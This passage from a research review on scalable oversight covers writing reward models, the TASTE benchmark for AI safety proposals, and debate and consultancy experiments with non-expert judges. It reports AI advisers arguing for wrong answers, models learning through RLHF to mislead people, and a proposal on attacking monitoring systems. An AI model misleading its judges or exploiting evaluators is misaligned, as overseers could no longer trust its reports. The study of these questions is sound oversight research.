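| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

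The edit-trained model has a ten-point lead over o3, but much of it comes from Synthetic Mirror, where a system can get every answer right by spotting the AI text. Without that set, the lead falls to 4.4 points (67.9 to 63.5). The two models do equally well on pairs of human passages, so training on corrections to AI prose may not have taught the model much about good writing in general.

Nine professional writers then checked the reward model's choices. For each of 100 drafts, a language model wrote 20 edited versions, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The writers ranked this version against the draft and a randomly chosen edit, and it did best, with an average rank of 1.58. Overall, the reward model's scores matched the writers' preferences in 66% of comparisons. When its scores for two versions differed by less than half a point, a single writer preferred the higher-scoring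 one only 55% of the time. When the scores differed by more than three points, this rose to 80%. An overseer could therefore trust large score differences and send close calls to an editor.

The model's scores for human writing are harder to trust. The researchers had trained it only on edited AI paragraphs, so they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and 80 that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each assigned 7.5. The retrained model then gave other passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and gave language models working from short prompts scores between 4.8 and 6.6. These results show that the model learned to recognise prose like that of prize-winners, but they are not independent evidence that such prose is better, because the researchers had built that assumption into the training scores.

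As with the predicted song ratings, a lay judge would need reasons to check. Some versions of the model did write reasons, but the best of these versions averaged 68.9%. They had learned from reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote by imitating a few examples from two professional writers, not from the editors' own reasons for their edits.

Researchers have since trained other reward models for writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites several from 2026, including one by Fein and colleagues, who also built the creative-writing benchmark LitBench. The paper argues that such automatic judges give an unreliable signal without stronger models or more data.

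### How much of a preference fits into words

Critiques, debates and rubrics all depend on words, so they cannot give a lay judge any part of an editor's standard that words leave out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much words leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts and records of how people responded to them, such as whether readers upvoted a story or a conference accepted a paper. The texts covered seven fields and 42 prediction tasks.

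For each task, they built three predictors of which texts people preferred:

- One used only programs, which can check, for example, whether computer code passes its tests.
- One added written criteria. A language model read each text and scored it on points such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud.
- One learned directly from the full texts and people's verdicts on them, and could also use the criteria scores.

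The articulability gap is the difference in accuracy between the full-text predictor and the one that uses written criteria. The verifiability gap is the difference in accuracy between the written-criteria predictor and one that uses only programs. Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a preferred text above one that people passed over, so guessing scores 0.5.

On a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full-text predictor 0.792. The criteria therefore captured 57% of the full-text predictor's improvement over chance (0.165 of 0.292). This percentage leaves out anything that none of the predictors could learn, whether noise or a subtle quality they all missed.

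Written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. The researchers were surprised that humour was at the top of that lower range. Programs did badly at predicting which jokes people liked, but written criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" did well. Shareability was another of the strongest criteria, though asking a language model how shareable a joke is comes close to asking it to predict the votes. That criterion may work because the model has already learned what people find funny, so it might not help a lay judge from another culture.

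The gap also depended on who was judging, and was smallest when experts picked winners from a pool and largest when many people voted. For fiction, written criteria captured everything that was predictable about best-of lists, but only 57% of what was predictable about crowd ratings. This is mildly encouraging for sandwiching tests that rely on a few experts.

### Reasons to doubt the gap

To check whether they had missed useful criteria, the researchers used a method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. If new searches mostly turn up criteria already on the list, few remain to be found. On the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.668. More criteria, better instructions and stronger judges did not close the gap.

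These tests covered criteria that language models proposed or that researchers had collected from existing guides. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and Spangher and colleagues accept that a good one might capture more.

The full-text predictor may also have learned features unrelated to quality. When the researchers looked for such features and removed their influence, its score on the Reddit stories fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. At 0.73, written criteria would capture about 72% of predictable preference instead of 57%, and the gap between their score and the full-text predictor's would be about half as large.

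All the trained predictors used one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the full-text results come from a single training run per task. A larger model might extract more from the texts and widen the gap. The verdicts record real behaviour, which has advantages over laboratory ratings, but an upvote partly measures attention and a citation may have little to do with a paper's quality.

The researchers acknowledge that even a real gap need not consist of tacit knowledge. Two people examined texts that the full-text predictor rated highly and the written criteria did not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but had trouble describing them more precisely. The written criteria may miss novelty simply because the language model scored each story separately, whereas the full-text predictor had trained on thousands of stories. An adviser could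 give a lay reader some of that context by mentioning, for example, that forty other stories use the same twist.

A language model applied the criteria, so the gap also doesn't directly measure what a lay judge would miss. A person who reads "the rhythm holds" may be unable to hear whether it does, and for that person written standards could leave out much more than 39%. A direct test would give one group of readers an editor's written criteria and another group twenty of the editor's corrections, then see which group better predicts the editor's next edits.

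### What gets lost when written criteria decide

If people use written criteria to choose or train a model's output, they may lose qualities that the criteria leave out. To study this, Spangher and colleagues had language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added human responses, and ranked them all with both the full-text predictor and the criteria predictor. The full-text predictor's top-ranked response averaged around the 70th percentile of the criteria ranking, while the criteria predictor's top-ranked response averaged only around the 60th percentile of the full-text ranking. A random pick would average the 50th.

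Choosing responses by the full text kept most of what the criteria reward, but choosing by the criteria lost more of what the full-text predictor had learned. Part of this difference may arise because the full-text predictor had access to the criteria scores. The researchers did not ask people which responses they preferred or train a model on either ranking.

Human-written texts provide more direct evidence because people's choices are known. When the two predictors picked different stories written for the same prompt, readers had favoured the full-text predictor's pick 1.5 times as often as the other's. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4.

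One of the generated examples suggests that the written criteria sometimes included the right quality, but the predictor based on them gave it too little weight. For a prompt about a necromancer, this predictor ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice highest. The scene got full marks for escalation and payoff but zero on both criteria about voice. The full-text predictor ranked a first-person account without dialogue highest, and that account got full marks for voice but zero for escalation and payoff. An editor could tell a lay judge that voice matters more than payoff in a particular story, but would have to decide this again for each story.

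### Concepts that models cannot pass on

The companion study mentioned earlier, in which one language model labels texts and another tries to work out the rule, gives a different view of how much words can convey. Of the 1,270 concepts that Spangher and colleagues tested, models could already communicate 321, and larger models did better on another 884. Performance on the remaining 65 levelled off at a low score. Adding a few labelled examples to a definition hardly helped on average.

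The 76% figure given earlier for human agreement covers only the 37 of these 65 concepts for which the researchers found human studies. People agreed less on the concepts that models could convey or were learning to convey. Of the 679 such concepts with human studies, people agreed poorly on 53%, including whether a text is balanced and free from bias. Whether models can explain a concept to each other therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether people can agree on it.

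The human studies often used trained annotators. In one, their agreement on whom a dark-humour meme was mocking had a kappa of 0.72. Lay judges might learn such concepts too, given similar training. It is also unclear whether a model could explain them to a person, because both the sender and the receiver in the experiment were models. The boundaries between the three groups are uncertain too, since 163 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group when the researchers resampled their data.

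### Training a storyteller with a rubric

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction using written criteria, without human ratings or a stronger teacher. They report better results than the dull, box-ticking stories that might be expected if such criteria leave out much of what makes a story good. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps and gave it half the total weight, so the model never had long to exploit any one of them.

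Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one by the trained model and one by the original, in random order. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time and were unanimous on 70.8% of comparisons. If the unanimity figure refers to overall preference, two annotators agreed about 80% of the time on average, for a kappa of about 0.53. That is better agreement than in many of the expert panels in other fields, and the results are evidence that training on written criteria can improve prose.

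However, the comparison was with a weak writer. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model won 40.0% of the time against an untrained model from the same family twice its size, and 27.9% against one more than three times its size. The annotators did not compare its stories with human writing. Criteria such as a clear plot may be enough to improve poor stories but not to distinguish between good ones. If so, these results are compatible with a large articulability gap.

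The same study provides the kind of training evidence that Spangher's team lacked. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the models' stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. When they trained models on a full but fixed rubric, rewards likewise kept rising after the stories had stopped improving.

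Changing the criteria and asking the judge to compare stories instead of scoring them both helped. With GPT-5.2 as judge, a model trained on scores from a fixed rubric beat the original 57.5% of the time. Switching from scores to comparisons raised this to 69.6%, and introducing the criteria gradually raised it to 73.9%. When a judge compares two whole stories, both the criterion it was given and its own taste can affect the verdict, so part of the gain may have come from preferences that nobody wrote down.

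A lay judge with a fixed checklist may have the same weakness as a fixed rubric, because an adviser who knows the list can defend a dull paragraph by showing that it meets every item. Experimenters could test this by showing the adviser the checklist in only some trials. They could also have an editor write a bad paragraph that satisfies the whole list and see whether readers reject it.

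## Research proposals in AI safety

Misjudging a wine or a short story does little harm, but misjudging research proposals matters more because some developers hope to have AI systems do safety research, and someone will have to decide which of the systems' ideas deserve months of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* discusses this plan. Wen and colleagues' agents had a score that measured how well they were doing, but a proposal has no score when someone has to decide whether to pursue it, and some proposals may never get one. Research on how future AI systems might misbehave can't yet be checked against those systems, which is one reason automated alignment research would be hard to supervise.

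Model-written research proposals can already enter real decisions. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues slipped two into a meeting that was choosing projects for a research fellowship. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The same team then built TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), which tests whether models can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer. They began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team settled on 45. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection kept three for each, 135 in all. One proposal would test whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully after seeing records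 of its own earlier work inside that system.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two pairs covered each question, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

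Before discussion, these preferences matched 53% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. With 328 comparisons, that is not clearly better than chance. The chess masters and the Australian wine critics did better, at 63% and about 64%. The researchers may have had a harder task, because one model had written all the proposals in the same format and the selection had removed many of the weaker ones.

They also had only 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, then an hour to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* calculated that this came to about 10 minutes per proposal and doubted that it was enough to form a considered opinion.

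Low agreement can also make a result look more interesting than it is. In a separate comparison without discussion, researchers preferred model-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. Choosing at random would have produced the same result, so it doesn't show that the model writes proposals as well as people do. Baig and colleagues also attribute the result mostly to noise.

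### What discussion changed

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the other pair's.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and selecting confident judgments alone raised it only to 59%. When the team did both, agreement reached 68%. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of them from one researcher, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way, and the rise from 59% could easily be chance.

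If the pattern is real, the researchers seem to have learned from discussion which of their judgments to trust, without their judgments improving overall. A researcher who discovers that they misread a proposal, or that their partner knows the area much better, can lower their confidence, which removes that judgment from the confident group. This would still be useful, because Bowman and colleagues want overseers to know when they have succeeded.

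Partners may also agree just to end an argument, or because one of them is more senior. Comparing their scores with the other pair's guards against this, because giving way to a partner does nothing to increase agreement with two people who weren't in the conversation. Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging the two partners' original scores gave the same benefit. It gave 57% agreement, which suggests that talking added something, though that figure comes from only 44 comparisons.

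The safeguard doesn't work against a bias that everyone shares. If a novel idea is easier to defend in conversation than a dull but necessary one, both pairs will tend to favour the novel one and so agree more often. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may well find the same arguments persuasive. The 68% is therefore some evidence against mere deference, but it can't show that the researchers found the better proposals.

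### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 summarise 129 disagreements, devise categories for them and sort them by main cause. The reliability of the share given for each cause therefore depends on how accurately the model sorted the disagreements.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
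| Different weighing of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and gaps in knowledge account for about a third of the disagreements. More time or a clearer proposal would probably resolve many of these.

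Disagreements about what a project would find are harder to resolve by talking, but an experiment could show who was right. Researchers can also disagree about how much novelty should count against tractability, which no experiment can settle. In one discussion about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), one researcher preferred a simple first step, checking whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their original rankings. There may be no correct verdict, as in Hume's example of readers who prefer Ovid or Tacitus.

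Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers only proposals from their own narrow specialities. That should reduce disagreements over what is likely to work, though few people may be qualified to check a verdict in a small speciality.

### What the filters kept

To build the final benchmark, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept a pair if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, leaving 92 pairs from 50 proposals. That researcher's preference in each pair became the reference verdict. Other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time, excluding seven pairs without a clear comparison.

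Requiring a large gap in scores increased agreement the most. Among confident judgments after discussion, it raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. It also removed most of the close comparisons. Nearly three-quarters of all scores were 2 or 3, so a gap of two points usually means one proposal was poor. Only eight of the 50 proposals in the benchmark scored 4 or 5. TASTE therefore mainly tests whether a judge can reject a weak idea, while someone with a research budget often has to choose between several good ones.

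The 77% also depends heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 reference verdicts. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them agreement falls to about 70%, implying about 86% on the pairs that include them. For most pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the team combined one person's score for the first with another's for the second. They think this slightly understates agreement, because people use the scale differently.

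### How the models did

Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an average of 52%. If all 19 models had guessed on 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60%, so the top score alone is weak evidence of skill. More encouragingly, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it scored 62% without the four overused proposals.

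The models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but many did anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. There were only 18 such pairs, but hiding the question raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across five leading models.

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 59% to 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' earlier judgments. When models saw examples, their reasoning often referred to which techniques a particular researcher liked, and in one case to how rarely the researcher gave a 4. Such gains may therefore come from predicting a particular researcher's scores better, without learning what makes a proposal good.

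These scores make research proposals hard to use in a sandwiching experiment, because a model that barely beats guessing can give little useful advice. The newest model in the results is Opus 5, from July 2026, so later models may do better.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Experts may find it easier to agree on how good a critique is than on whether the position it attacks is right. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects short texts that defend a position in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, along with critiques of each text. Raters score only the critiques, from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the critique's target is, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct.

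One text claims to derive an "ought" from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds right but is mistaken, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.05 or less. Another critique points out that the "ought" is hidden in the claim that all her beliefs are true, and it received at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4, then a leading model, gave the first critique 0.9.

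The raters first scored critiques without seeing one another's scores, then discussed the large disagreements. They were supposed to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. The dataset keeps the original scores. In a test on 52 critiques, four to six people rated each one and spent seven or eight hours in meetings. They brought nearly all the large disagreements to within 0.3. The three that remained were about how to read a text, how compelling a thought experiment was, and whether the position had already allowed for the objection. In one case, raters who disagreed about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

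Unlike TASTE with its other pair, this test had no second group that discussed the same critiques separately. But before the meetings, Emery Cooper, the main rater, rechecked most of these ratings without seeing the other raters' scores. This reduced the average gap between them and the group's eventual scores from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could consult models' ratings but thought they added little, so careful rereading seems to have produced much of the agreement before anyone could feel pressure to conform. The group's scores include Cooper's own, which may exaggerate the improvement somewhat.

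Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts by August 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score about 85. The best models were well below that in August, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start approaching it within about a year. Opus 5 led their combined index with 73.6, although the rated arguments make up only 60% of it.

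A model could score well partly by learning one person's standards, because Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. In the 2025 version, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, while critiques by models were disproportionately weak. A model could also gain points, then, by recognising who wrote a critique, much as a reader could match the fiction experts by spotting AI prose.

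Both this dataset and TASTE treat what their experts agree on as the correct answer. The rated arguments can show whether a model judges reasoning as these experts do, but not whether it reaches true conclusions. TASTE can show whether a model could stand in for a particular group of researchers in giving feedback on ideas. If a model had better judgment than those researchers, TASTE would mark it wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

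### Scoring research choices by results

Existing reviews and citation records for finished papers provide a larger supply of verdicts. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as verdicts. These scores are still expert opinion, although the reviewers could also judge the finished work. *TastyBench* instead uses an outcome, the rate at which a paper collects citations, but describes this as probably a flawed measure of good research.

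*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the results of the research itself. It consists of eight machine-learning tasks that a program can score. The tasks are secret, but an unused one shows the general idea. The goal is to select training text in nine languages so that a small language model predicts new text as well as possible.

The model under test acts as the researcher. It proposes an experiment, another model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. The coding model is always Opus 4.8, so the tested model's programming skill has little effect on its score. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The final score comes from test data that the researcher never sees.

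Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A measure called the compute multiplier compares the model with the best human attempt on each task. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The comparison favors the experts, because it sets the models' typical performance over six attempts against the best human attempt. But there are only eight tasks, and multipliers often varied greatly between them. The transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed also showed a weakness in how the models interpreted results. In the strongest human attempts, the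 experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

Opus 4.8 scored 55% on TASTE, not clearly better than guessing, but its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, not far below the best human attempts. Noise in the TASTE verdicts may hide some of its skill. The tasks are also very different, because a model on TasteVal can try an idea, see the result and change course, while on TASTE it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this feedback matters by hiding the scoring method and scores in four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

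TasteVal scores choices of experiments by their outcomes, which can prove experts wrong, so it supports the claim that a model chooses experiments better than skilled researchers do. TASTE can't support that claim because it measures agreement with experts. The claim covers only problems that someone else has already chosen and found a way to score. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking worthwhile problems in their definition of research taste, but they don't test it. Much of the disagreement among the researchers in TASTE was about which problems are worthwhile.

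Carrying out the TASTE proposals would be a more direct check, but it would be expensive. The fellowship projects they were modelled on give two people four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month, so completing all 50 proposals in the benchmark at that rate would take 400 person-months and up to $3 million of computing. Starting with proposals on which researchers disagreed about a fact would be cheaper. If one researcher expects a detector trained on known jailbreaks to catch new ones and another doesn't, a small experiment could show who is right before anyone funds the whole project.

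## Debate and other aids for the non-expert judge

Researchers have tested chat windows, consultancy, debate and written critiques in controlled experiments, nearly always using questions with a known right answer. These aids often help, but less reliably when the judge can already see all the evidence, as someone comparing two paragraphs or two recordings usually can.

### Questioning one unreliable model

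In their 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues let people question a model however they liked. On the exam questions, the participants and the model each scored 57.2% alone, but participants using the model scored 75.4%. On the story questions, people with five minutes to skim the text scored 48.6%, the model scored 59.2%, and the two together scored 76.8%. Better prompting raised the model's own scores to about 66% and 67%, still well short of the combined scores.

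Participants learned to cross-examine the model. Some asked about each answer option in a separate conversation. With the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and then looked for it in the text. They found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, because it tended to make things up or rely on weak hints.

It isn't clear how much the cross-examination helped. A participant who scored 57.2% on the exam by guessing among four options whenever they didn't know the answer would have known about 43% of the answers. If they had answered those questions themselves and copied the model on the rest, they would have scored 75.6%, almost exactly what people with the model achieved. The same strategy would give 72% on the story questions, so checking quotations may have helped there.

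Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected the same thing after reanalysing the exam data. Participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because people talked longest about the hardest questions. Either way, answering what you know and deferring to the model on the rest is a concern, because it adds nothing once the model knows everything the person does.

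Their own experiment used questions that few laypeople could answer, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions with two options each. They scored 55% alone and 71% after chatting with GPT-3.5, an already old model that they knew was usually right. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its answers. They chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but their overall score implies that they chose the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

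Half of the participants first read a model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They scored 73%, while the others scored 69%. The researchers found no clear overall benefit, though the arguments seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching online, and GPT-4 also guided one group on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

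### Two advocates and a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human advocates, most of them from New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science fiction story that only the advocates could read. They could show the judge short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges usually started with close to 50% confidence in each answer. They chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

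Consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for debaters, but a dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that mattered. Judges' failure to obtain key evidence contributed to 52% of their mistakes in consultancy. In a debate, the opponent can produce the missing passage. Michael and colleagues also think judges could give a claim some credit just because the other side hadn't refuted it.

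Debate no longer had an advantage when GPT-4 was the adviser. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved debates between models by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Without being able to read the whole story they were asked about, human judges scored 60% with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. People who can read the whole story score about 89% on similar questions. Judges that were themselves language models scored 48%, 54% and 76% respectively. More persuasive advocates made these AI judges more accurate in debates but less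 accurate in consultancies. Letting human judges ask questions during a debate made no difference.

Khan and colleagues limit their claim to debates where the advocates can show the judge verified evidence. Without verified quotations, the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who hadn't seen the story would never find out.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

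*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker models as judges and included problems in mathematics, code and logic that the judge could see in full. On those problems, debate improved on consultancy by less than it had with stories hidden from the judge, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a trial meant to create a gap in understanding between human judges and their advisers. Five people who had never programmed saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. They were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies in the first pilot, and in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies in the second, which used harder code. Nobody measured how they would have done alone, though guessing would give 50%.

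The researchers don't count this against debate, because the dishonest advisers were too weak to provide a real test. In one problem, the code counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world". A consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 resorted to claiming that the phrase met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical way, and the judge took this as a sign of lying. On the harder problems, the honest advisers also made many mistakes.

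### Judges who start out wrong

A judge who already holds a mistaken opinion has to be persuaded to change it, not only informed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in each group. After consultancy, accuracy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before.

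In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of their judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing claims, with no hidden text. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

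The study's 507 human judgments cover five conditions, and the percentages imply that only 92 judges were in the main debate condition. This group started below 50%, so judges who dropped their views and guessed at random would have gained almost nine points, more than half of the improvement. If all 92 had guessed, they would have matched or beaten the group's final score of 57.6% about 9% of the time. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate weakens mistaken beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

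Accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined several judges' answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. They calculated this from answers they already had, so it isn't a separate confirmation that debate works. If each judge is right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 66% of the time, so voting seems to have helped no more than it helps a panel of critics. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate didn't improve accuracy.

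Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0% and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so there were fewer mistakes for a debate to correct and more right answers it could change to wrong ones.

### One critique instead of a debate

Developers would like to use AI judges because training a model takes far more verdicts than people can supply. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate makes such verdicts more accurate. A strong model solved a problem in code or logic, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged the solution. Neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. For comparison, the first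 model defended its solution without a critic.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. The judge's accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points in both logic pairings and 8 in one of the three code pairings. After mathematics was added in June 2026, the critic had helped in five of eight pairings. Elasky and Nakasako had found no meaningful benefit in an earlier study with other models.

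In the original five pairings, the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. One of the unsuccessful judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the critic wrote.

Even the successful judges may have often copied their critics. In the code pairing that improved, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because hard problems are hard for both models. But a judge that mostly copies its critic offers little protection against a deliberately misleading critic, and these experiments didn't include one. A commenter on the June update objected that a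 critic who is free to agree is just an aid for the grader, and that oversight research needs to test adversaries.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing. Older evidence suggests that critiques help people too. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. However, critics sometimes invent flaws.

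### Why the results differ

The table gives human judges' accuracy in percent. An arrow separates the same judges' scores before and after the aid.

| Experiment | Alone | One adviser | Arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2 | 75.4 | – |
| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | 48.6 | 76.8 | – |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
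| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, two pilots | – | 100 and 90 | 80 and 80 |
| Recchia and colleagues, with chat | 55 | 69 | 73 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | – | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | – | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

Debate reached its highest scores when the advocates had a text that the judge couldn't see. In those experiments, the judge could read as well as the advocates and lacked only the relevant passages. Debate helped partly because each side searched the text for lines that hurt the other's case. If the judge already has the text, an advocate has to explain why a line matters, which is harder than finding it.

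When the adviser is much more skilled than the judge, the judge has more to gain from the advice but also finds it harder to check. The beginner in the second game of Deception Chess had trouble checking the advice for this reason. If the gap is too small, as in the pairings where the critic was no better than the judge, the adviser has nothing to offer.

Judges' existing beliefs also affect how much they can improve. Carro's judges could gain by giving up a false belief. Recchia's participants correctly believed that the model was usually right, and anyone who rejected its answer without a good reason was likely to do worse.

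Some of debate's advantage over consultancy comes from the experimental setup. In most of these studies, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, and the judges' overall accuracy implies that they were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. At those rates, judges would match debate's 84% accuracy if consultants were honest about 86% of the time. Judges would probably trust such consultants more, though, which would make the remaining lies more effective. So debate may add little when an adviser is nearly always honest, and is most useful when the judge has good reason to suspect the adviser.

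### Training a model against its judge

In most of these experiments, the advisers had little chance to learn what persuades a particular judge, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts gets thousands of chances. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect stand-in for human approval taught models to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade them even when the models were wrong.

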